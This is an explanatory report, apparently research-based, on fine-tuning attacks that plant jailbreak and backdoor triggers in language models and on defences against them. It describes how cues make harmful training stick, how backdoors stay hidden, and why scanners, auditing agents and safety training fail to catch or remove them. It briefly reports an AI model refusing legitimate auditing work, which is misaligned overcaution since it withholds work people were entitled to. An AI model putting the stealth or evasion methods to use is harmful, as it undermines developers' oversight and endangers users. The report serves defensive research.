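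TamperBench shows little sign that strong attacks affect newer models differently from older ones. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences, including Llama 3 models from 2024 and Qwen3 models from 2025, all had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85 after malicious attacks. But scores this high might hide even a substantial difference in how quickly the models learn harmful behaviour.

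Extra training by the developer also had no consistent effect. Chat-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after attacks than their base models. At 4 billion parameters, the chat model's average score after malicious attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base model. For Llama 3, the chat models were more harmful than the base models, mostly because they gave better answers.

The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, were released in spring 2025. Even if vulnerability increased until then, developers have since changed both their models and their safeguards, so we can't assume the trend continues in models released in 2026.

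### Defences built in before release

Developers can't supervise how a model is used after they publish its weights, so any protection has to be built into the model beforehand. Several research groups have tried to train models whose refusals survive later fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues note that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside researchers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

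In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, each of the 21 models, including the five with added defences, was vulnerable to at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74 without much loss of ability. The most resistant was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR, a method that simulates harmful fine-tuning and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. They attribute 8 percentage points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

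Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing on a test with ten options per question. Ordinary training on the data used for CTRL did similar damage, so the data or training settings may be the cause rather than the method. Attacks on the Llama models with either defence still reached average scores of at least 0.70. The seventh defence, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three models and had no effect on the other two.

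Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that two such defences also failed against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

Some defences did better when the attack was weaker. Hossain and colleagues limited raw harmful tuning to 64 training steps and a 2% poisoning rate, and searched for the settings that made two of the defences most effective against it. One of these, Booster, trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. It reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A version of TAR reduced the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

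A short training run with 2% harmful data is closer to what a fine-tuning API might allow, so Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is encouraging for providers. But the weakened attack was raw harmful tuning with no cue. Undefended models with scores of 0.39 to 0.56 are in the middle range, where a competing-objectives prompt has its largest advantage. A defence that works against plain harmful examples might not work against the same examples with such a prompt added.

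## Why might a cue make harmful training take hold more strongly?

Nobody has established why a cue can make a fine-tuning attack more severe. Murphy and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the effect for jailbreak prompts or for backdoor triggers that seem unrelated to safety.

Three explanations seem plausible. A jailbreak prompt may bring the model closer to complying before the harmful training starts. If the same cue appears in every harmful example, the model may learn to associate compliance with that one feature. Or the cue may bring out a separate persona, which training can make harmful while leaving the model's usual character mostly unchanged. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same attack. Some of the training answers also open with compliant phrases, and these openings may account for part of the measured gain.

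### A head start from the jailbreak prompt

The first explanation is easiest to follow in log-odds. The refusal log-odds for a request are

ln( probability of refusing / probability of complying )

A value of 0 means that the model is equally likely to do either, and each extra point multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7. Suppose that a model's refusal log-odds are 6 for a plain harmful request and 2 for the same request with a jailbreak prompt, and that harmful training lowers both by 3:

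| | Plain request | Request with the jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before training | 6 | 2 |
| Refusals before training | 99.8% | 88% |
| Log-odds after training | 3 | −1 |
| Refusals after training | 95% | 27% |

The training shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both columns, but it lowers the refusal rate by about 5 percentage points in one and 61 in the other. A model that is very likely to refuse can therefore move a long way towards complying before its answers noticeably change.

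This also means that a prompt could provide a useful head start even if it barely changes the refusal rate on its own. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, GPT-4 refused 94.8% of requests after raw harmful tuning and 52.1% after jailbreak-tuning with a competing-objectives prompt. Those rates correspond to log-odds of 2.9 and 0.1, so a head start of 2.8 would explain the whole gap. When the training data contained no harmful examples, the prompt lowered refusals by about 2 percentage points. A fall from 99.9% to 98% would be a head start of 3.0, which is enough, but a fall from 97% to 95% would be a head start of only 0.5. A test with 60 prompts is too small to distinguish these cases reliably.

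The calculation assumes that the effects of prompting and training add up in log-odds. Two results on other ways of changing a model's behaviour give this some support, though neither concerns fine-tuning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) examined steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. The log-odds of the model acting out a given persona changed linearly with the strength of the steering, so the probability of that behaviour followed an S-shaped curve. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses a similar sum for jailbreaks that put example answers in the prompt. It starts from the model's prior leaning towards safety, adds evidence from each harmful example and subtracts evidence from each harmless one.

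Training also probably wouldn't lower both log-odds by the same amount. If p is the probability that the model complies, the pressure from a compliant training example is proportional to 1 − p. In the invented case, this starts out nearly equal, at 0.998 for the plain request and 0.88 for the one with the jailbreak prompt. By the time the prompted model complies 73% of the time, the pressure on it has fallen to 0.27. Raw harmful tuning should therefore catch up eventually. Judging by GPT-4's scores, it may have been doing so at a 2% poisoning rate, but not at 0.5%.

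*Inoculation Prompting* suggests a related explanation for its results on insecure code. If a prompt already brings out an unwanted trait, the model predicts the training examples better, so there is less pressure to change its behaviour in general. A prompt that described the trait reduced emergent misalignment, but a meaningless trigger and a similar-looking prompt that left out the trait did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model to link one name with capital letters and another with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these links worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. A prompt's effect before training can therefore change what training does, though these experiments measured behaviour without the prompt, and an attacker cares about behaviour when it is present.

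A head start doesn't explain the effect of meaningless triggers very well. A list of unrelated words gives a model no evident reason to comply, and Murphy and colleagues found that such triggers do not work as jailbreaks. The year trigger lowered GPT-4's refusals to 67.9%, which is 2.2 points of log-odds below raw harmful tuning. For a head start to explain that gap, a plain statement about the date would have had to multiply the untuned model's odds of complying by almost nine. That seems unlikely, although it could have meant a fall in refusals from 99.9% to 99.1%, which would have been too small for the researchers to notice.

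Training can also give a cue an effect that it lacked before. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky advice under a particular prompt, then tested it with three cues that resembled the prompt. Before this fine-tuning, 2% of the model's answers to questions outside the training distribution were misaligned, with or without a cue. Afterwards, the rate was 17% without a cue and between 27% and 37% with one. If the strongest cue had already had an effect that training left unchanged, the earlier rate with that cue would have been about 5.5% rather than 2%.

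### One feature shared by every harmful example

A meaningless trigger might strengthen the effect of harmful training because it never changes. Harmful requests differ in subject, wording and length, so what the model learns from one applies only partly to the next. If they all contain the same cue, whatever the model learns about the cue applies in full to every later request with that cue.

A very simple model shows how this could produce the pattern seen in jailbreak-tuning. Describe each request by two numbers, the first for whether it is harmful and the second for whether it contains the cue. A plain harmful request is (1, 0) and one with the cue is (1, 1). In a linear model, training on one request changes the log-odds for another in proportion to their dot product, which counts the features they share:

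| | Tested without the cue | Tested with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the cue | 1 | 1 |
| Trained with the cue | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the refusal log-odds start at 6 in every case and each shared feature lowers them by 3. The model then refuses 95% of requests in three of the conditions, but only 50% when the cue appears in both training and testing. The cue makes the attack more severe even though it has no effect on the untuned model.

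Language models aren't linear, and nobody knows how large the second number would be for a real cue. But if this explanation is right, a cue that changes the model's activations a lot should work better than one that barely changes them. A list of unrelated words should also stop helping if the attacker uses different words in each example, because the examples would no longer share the feature.

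The harmless examples may also matter. They never contain the cue, so training on them does not directly weaken a link between the cue and compliance. A general shift towards compliance could also change the model's answers to harmless requests, and training on the harmless examples would then counteract it. This effect was probably weak in Murphy and colleagues' data, because most of the harmless examples were book passages and none were refusals.

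Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tested the effect of harmless data directly, though not with harmful requests. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to use outdated names when answering questions about birds. All 600 examples contained the same trigger, a person's name. When they then asked the model general questions that included the trigger, it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers. Adding 20,000 similar examples with other people's names and current bird names to the training data raised this to 71.9%. The persona remained rare without the trigger.

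They found a smaller effect on misalignment. A model trained only on examples of reward hacking, all with the same system prompt, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Another model was trained on a dataset of the same size, in which 20% of the examples were reward hacking and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. It gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the prompt used for reward hacking and 4.5% of the time under the ordinary one.

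The harmless data had to resemble the poisoned data for the full effect. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when the harmless data was a general instruction dataset and 6.0% when it was mathematics problems. The trigger was also necessary, at least in an experiment that taught models to answer in German. When Clarke and colleagues removed the distinguishing names from that data, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

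They explain these results with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the data can't show which of them is responsible for the unusual behaviour. Harmless examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. The share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversations containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

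Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated harmless data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no harmless data. Adding 100,000 matching harmless examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

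These results support the idea that contrast helps a model link behaviour to a trigger, but they may not explain the severity of jailbreak-tuning. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested their models on questions unlike the poisoned task, whereas jailbreak-tuning uses harmful requests in both training and testing. In their experiment with a small image classifier, contrast extended the backdoor to new kinds of input but added almost nothing on the kind they had poisoned. They added a white patch to the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. Including harmless examples of those digits raised the patch's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked, with or without the harmless examples.

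The harmless data in Murphy and colleagues' experiments also matched the harmful requests poorly, so the regression model would predict little benefit from it. When they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro with no harmless data, the list of unrelated words still weakened refusals more than raw harmful tuning did. If a shared feature explains that result, that feature must work without contrast from harmless examples.

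### A separate persona behind the cue

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful and harmless assistant, but a model can take on other personas when a prompt calls for them. If a cue brings out a different persona, harmful training might change it easily, because safety training has shaped it less than the default one. The new persona could then be more harmful than the default assistant, which would still refuse harmful requests when the cue is absent. This would explain both the severity and the stealth of a backdoor.

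Most of the evidence for separate personas concerns how far a behaviour stays within the context in which the model learned it. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under a coding-style system prompt and less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, with rates of 31.2% and less than 2.1%.

The subject of a question can act as the cue too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were harmless except for those for fish dishes, which included something poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions. When the same questions were changed to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

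They argue that fine-tuning can reduce its loss either by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or by changing it only in contexts that resemble the training data. Harmless data reduces the general change but can leave much of the context-specific one. Because the hidden behaviour extends broadly beyond the training task, they suggest that the model learns conditional personas.

These experiments show that a behaviour can stay confined to a cue, but not that the cue makes it more severe. Measuring that would have required training on equally bad examples without the coding features. Averaged over all the test questions, misalignment under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, so there was no sign that confinement strengthened it. The exception was a question offering the model a wish, on which GPT-4o was more misaligned at one share of insecure code than at a larger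 one. That difference persisted with six training runs at each share, and it resembles the effect that Clarke and colleagues found.

The experiment with the Hitler persona comes closer to measuring severity, because models trained with an extra cue claimed the persona far more often when the cue was present. The same kinds of system prompt had no consistent effect on models trained without a cue, which suggests training with the cue mattered. But the cue's meaning may also have made the persona easier to learn.

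To explain why some behaviours stay confined to the context they were trained in while others spread, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that all contexts share a default persona, with more specific personas built on top of it. Training in a context close to the default should change the default persona, so its effects should spread widely. Training in a distant context should mostly change the persona specific to that context.

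To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, such as reward hacking and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts each, which made 120 models in all. They measured how far each prompt moved the original model's activations from their default state, and compared this with how narrowly the behaviour generalised after training:

narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

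The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of 0.72 means distance accounts for about half the variation in narrowness. The abstract describes the 0.72 figure as a correlation with similarity to the default, but the analysis measured distance.

They also reduced the distance by first training Qwen3-4B to respond under one persona prompt as it would by default. Reward hacking later learned under that prompt was no longer confined to it, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. This is better evidence that distance matters than the correlation alone, though the extra training may have changed the model in other ways.

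A cue that carries no character may not bring out a separate persona at all. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a fixed trigger as the system message. They then asked general questions unrelated to finance, both with the trigger and under five other prompts. They repeated the training with a KL penalty for changing the model's responses under its default prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

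| Trigger | No penalty, with trigger | No penalty, other prompts | Penalty, with trigger | Penalty, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| String of digits | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

Without the penalty, the misalignment spread well beyond prompts containing the trigger, whichever trigger was used. It spread least with the unusual persona, as the hierarchy would predict, and most with the two meaningless strings. The training data contained no normal answers to prompts without the trigger, so it didn't teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. Clarke and colleagues also found that training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt, and that adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misalignment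 to prompts with the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the same advice without a trigger, so we can't tell from these rates whether a trigger increases severity. The penalty is a partial test of whether confining the behaviour to the trigger makes it more severe, and in this experiment confinement had no consistent effect of that kind. The behaviour became much better hidden, with misalignment under other prompts falling by 25 to 46 points, but the average rate with the trigger barely changed, from 61.4% to 62.7%. The rate rose by about 12 points for the string of digits and fell by 6 for the unusual persona.

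Measurements of a model's internal state are consistent with the persona explanation, but also with others. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the one used in training. Across other prompts, the rate correlated more strongly with how closely the model's activations resembled those from training (rank correlation 0.89) than with how closely the prompt's text resembled the training prompt (0.67). The model could produce this pattern if it had learned a persona, or if it had linked the behaviour to any other internal feature that the training examples shared.

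### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about what would happen to a cue's advantage over raw harmful tuning if researchers changed the cue or the model:

| Experiment | Head start | Shared feature | Separate persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, train the model to refuse requests with a jailbreak prompt as firmly as plain ones | The advantage disappears | The advantage remains | The advantage remains if the prompt still changes the persona |
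| Replace a fixed list of unrelated words with a new list in every training and test example | Little advantage with either kind of list | The advantage shrinks or disappears | The advantage remains only if any odd list brings out the same persona |
| Compare two cues that change refusals and activations equally, only one of which suggests a character | Equal advantages | Equal advantages | A larger advantage for the cue that suggests a character |

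The experiment with varied word lists would be the simplest to run, because it changes only the training and test prompts. If a fixed list made harmful training take hold more strongly and varied lists of the same length did not, a general effect of extra text could not explain the result. A head start would also be an unlikely explanation, provided that the fixed and varied lists affected the untuned model similarly.

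Refusal counts are too coarse for checking whether a cue provides a head start. Researchers with access to the weights could instead measure the probability that the model begins a compliant answer, which would distinguish a model that refuses 99.9% of the time from one that refuses 99%. They would also need to keep the training answers identical across conditions, so that the effect of a compliant opening in those answers is not mistaken for an effect of the cue. Training should be moderate, since very light or very heavy training can hide a real head start. Each condition would need several training runs, because changing the random seed alone can alter the results, as it did in the Hitler persona experiment.

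## How well can these backdoors be detected and removed?

Once defenders know the trigger, they can remove almost all of a backdoor's effect, at least in the small open models that researchers have tested. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, and so is picking out one attacker among thousands of honest customers. Defenders' options depend heavily on whether they can inspect the training data, the model's answers, its weights, or its weights from before fine-tuning.

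### Auditing the training data and the model's answers

A fine-tuning provider has the customer's dataset and can question the model before and after training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an auditing agent with the same access. The agent is a language model that uses software tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and then rates its risk from 0 to 10. It could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models, and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or with changes such as an added phrase.

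Being able to change the benchmark matters most for backdoors, because ordinary safety tests lack the trigger that the training data contains. An agent that notices a suspicious phrase in the data can add it to the benchmark and see whether the model stops refusing.

The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight attacked models and five harmless ones. One attack hid insecure code behind a backdoor trigger. The others included two ciphers, two attacks that relied on a system prompt, and a dataset with only 1% adversarial examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the percentage of attack audits that ended in a detection, depending on the share of harmless audits that the researchers accepted as false alarms:

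| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Unmodified benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and modified benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus dataset summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless, which is expected if most of the attacks need a particular cue. The dataset summary helped with the attack that used only 1% adversarial examples. An auditor who reads 20 random examples from that dataset has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing an adversarial one.

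The best result, 56.2%, is 90 detections in 160 audits. It depends on allowing a single false alarm, because the five harmless models received only 100 audits in total. With no false alarms allowed, the same set of tools made only 10 detections. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the audits covered only five harmless datasets.

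Those five datasets may also be unrepresentative, because Egler and colleagues chose some difficult cases, including text in a little-used language and insecure code meant for teaching. Ordinary customers' jobs might cause fewer false alarms. Some of the training had also slightly weakened the model's refusals, so a high risk score was not always a mistake.

The agent gave the backdoored model some of its highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suggest this was because the agent's training data probably described such attacks. The trigger came from a well-known earlier paper, so an unfamiliar one might be harder to recognise. However, the usual jailbreak-tuning dataset should be easier to audit, because it contains openly harmful text and most of the attack datasets did not.

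Repeating the audit also helped. In one test, a second agent read ten earlier audits and then investigated further. When agents could only inspect the training data and query both models, this raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so ten audits would add less than a tenth to the cost. A newer model might also do better than Claude Sonnet 4, provided it did not refuse the task. The researchers avoided the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

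### Why most flagged jobs would be innocent

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if attacks are rare. The share of flags that are correct is

dm / (dm + f(1 − m))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and m is the malicious share of all jobs. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. At a detection rate of 50%, the rounded figure that Egler and colleagues use in their conclusion, the agent would catch 50 attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest jobs. Only 50 of the 1,049 flags, or 4.8%, would be correct. The measured detection rate of 56.2% raises this to just 5.3%.

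Catching more attacks can't solve the problem alone. Even if an agent caught all 100 attacks, only 9% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for half of the flags to be correct at a 50% detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, researchers would need about 6,000 independent audits of harmless jobs without a single false alarm.

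The result also depends on how common attacks are, which outsiders do not know. If 1% of jobs were malicious, about a third of the flags would be correct. Because the false-alarm rate is so uncertain, the 4.8% in the first example could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 60%.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually has its weights but not its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this situation. The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or of the hidden behaviour. It relies on three signals:

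- Backdoored models memorise their poisoned training data unusually well. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often produced poisoned examples, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes the model's internal computation. The rest of the prompt draws little information from the trigger, and the output often becomes more predictable.
- Incomplete or altered versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact wording.

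The scanner generates 510 outputs from the model and looks for strings that keep recurring. It adds each candidate string x to some ordinary prompts p and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing those tokens. H mainly measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

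Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Two rival detectors did worse on these models than in their own papers, which is a reason to be cautious about detection rates reported only by a method's developers.

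The main tests did not include a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the scanner as described seems poorly suited to finding one. It tests candidate triggers on simple, harmless questions, which a model with such a backdoor would answer normally even with the trigger present. The predictability signal could also reverse, because refusals tend to follow a formula and a trigger that replaces them with detailed answers might make the output less predictable. A defender could instead test with harmful requests and measure compliance, but would then need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

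Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and does not work on models available only through an API. Bullwinkel and colleagues also focused on fixed triggers, but they point out that a trigger may depend on context, or that an attacker may train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

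The scanner may find little when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first signal on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft's scanner might have found more, because it varies how it generates text to get more diverse outputs, while this test used only one method.

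Backdoors also vary in how readily they respond to inexact triggers. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, but the Phi-4-mini models responded much less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful responses. By contrast, Souly and colleagues' Llama models refused most harmful requests that contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

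### Comparing a model with its original weights

A defender who also has the original weights can see directly what changed. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends comparing each new version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. It gave this advice after its researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety tests, but the trigger made it issue an attacker's command.

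This was direct editing of the weights, not fine-tuning, and the difference affects what a comparison can reveal. Direct editing makes large changes to a few weight vectors, while legitimate fine-tuning makes changes throughout the model. One could measure how concentrated the changes are:

concentration = (sum of the ten largest squared changes) / (sum of all squared changes)

The concentration is 1 if an attacker edits only ten vectors, and 0.0001 if fine-tuning changes 100,000 vectors by equal amounts. Real fine-tuning would change vectors less evenly, but it would probably still be easy to tell apart from the attacker's edit.

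A fine-tuning attack would probably look like any other fine-tuning on this measure, because it changes the weights through the same process. The comparison would still expose a publisher who claimed that a fine-tuned model was the untouched original. A fine-tuning provider would learn much less from it, because the provider already knows that every customer's job changes the weights.

Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to look for them, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

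### Training a model to report its own trigger

If defenders know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, they can try to make the model identify its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, first trained backdoored models on their original data with questions and answers reversed, so that each model learned to predict a prompt from its response. This alone achieved little. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly proposed triggers and received a reward for those that worked.

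To calculate the reward for a jailbreak backdoor, the researchers added the proposed trigger to ten harmful requests and measured the share that the model answered:

reward = (success + success × brevity) / 2

The brevity score falls from 1 as the proposed trigger gets longer. If a three-token proposal works on eight of the ten requests, it scores 0.8 for success and 0.95 for brevity, so the reward is 0.78. A short proposal that never works earns no reward. The researchers also kept a store of promising proposals, because correct guesses were too rare at first for the model to learn from them.

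For the five kinds of backdoor tested, the average overlap between the real trigger and the best of five proposed triggers was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between about 0.54 and 1 (an exact match) afterwards. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly during training.

The recovered triggers helped remove the backdoor. Shen and colleagues paired them with harmful requests and safe responses, added these examples to the original training data and trained the poisoned model again. The jailbreak backdoor's success rate fell from 79.4% to 4.7%. With triggers from an existing gradient-based search method, it fell only to 73.9%. The model's general knowledge was about the same after the repair, while its score on a test of excessive refusal fell from 58.8% to 54.8%.

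The method needs the weights, the poisoned training data and a known type of misbehaviour. It is reasonable to assume that a provider worried about fine-tuning attacks knows the type, because it already suspects that customers want the model to comply with harmful requests. But a provider with the data might find a repeated phrase with less effort by searching the data for it. The method did depend on the data, since reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped the reversed examples.

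Finding a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour does not prove that there was an attack. Shen and colleagues' coding model proposed several natural phrases that led to vulnerable code even though nobody had planted them. A defender would therefore need to check whether such phrases also affect the original model.

Recovering a trigger without the poisoned data is harder. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the hidden behaviour and that the trigger was a meaningful condition, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method identified the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

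### Detecting the trigger while someone is using it

A provider that runs the model can also wait for the attacker to supply the trigger. This suits a fine-tuning API, where the attacker has to send the trigger to the provider's servers to get a harmful answer.

One way to detect a backdoor is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work in which probes scored above 99% AUROC at detecting that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Some of the probes worked with no information about the trigger in their training examples.

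Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender scanning an unused model does not have. This is less of a problem for a provider watching live use, because the attacker sends those prompts. But the high score is weak evidence of how a probe would perform against an attacker who had trained the model to evade it. The score also does not give the false-alarm rate, which matters even more in live use than in audits because harmless messages would vastly outnumber those that trigger the backdoor.

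Another method, BEAT, combines each incoming message with a known harmful request and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse, which should happen if the message contains a jailbreak trigger. In Shen and colleagues' tests, BEAT classified every message correctly for one jailbreak backdoor but did no better than chance on another that an attacker could install with harmless-looking data. A filter that looked for the trigger the model itself had reported was 99.8% accurate on the first backdoor and 91.6% accurate on the second. Each test used only 100 triggered and 100 harmless messages.

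### Why ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors

The best-known study of removal is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. In one task, a trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence instead of answering helpfully. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave another. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

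A calculation shows why training without the trigger may do so little. As with compliant examples, the pressure from a refusal example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability that the model refuses. A backdoored model that refuses 99% of plain requests and 5% of triggered ones gives:

| Training example | Probability of refusal | Pressure to refuse more |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.99 | 0.01 |
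| Harmful request with the trigger | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The triggered example gives a training signal 95 times as strong as the plain one. Training on plain requests can still weaken a backdoor, as it did with Cao and colleagues' short triggers, but it gives little training signal when the model already behaves well on those requests.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness if the defender's prompts do not contain the real trigger. The model can learn to behave well on the defender's guesses but still misbehave on the real trigger. This would also make inexact versions of the trigger less likely to work, which would remove one of the clues that Microsoft's scanner uses.

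Later work shows how much the choice of trigger matters when repairing a model. Shen and colleagues modelled their repair on the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, but used the triggers that their models had learned to report. On their version of the insecure-code backdoor, the rate of vulnerable code when the trigger was present fell from 53.6% to zero. Their coding model had 7 billion parameters, so this does not show that the same repair would work on a much larger one.

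Removing a backdoor may not always require knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of changing the words of the prompt. In principle, the right disturbance could reproduce the effect of an undiscovered trigger. The method improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested, but did not guarantee that a backdoor was gone.

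A defender who disables only the internal features that best detect a trigger could still leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. It found features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch. Removing certain features from the model's main stream of activations did suppress the switch.

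### Repairing a model from one reported failure

Patcher, the repair method from Gao and colleagues, starts with a single prompt and the unsafe response it produced. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, but not the poisoned data. The method assumes that if the prompt contains a trigger, the unsafe response depends unusually strongly on the trigger's tokens.

For each token i in the prompt x, Patcher calculates a sensitivity score:

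Sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ[−ln p(r | x)]‖

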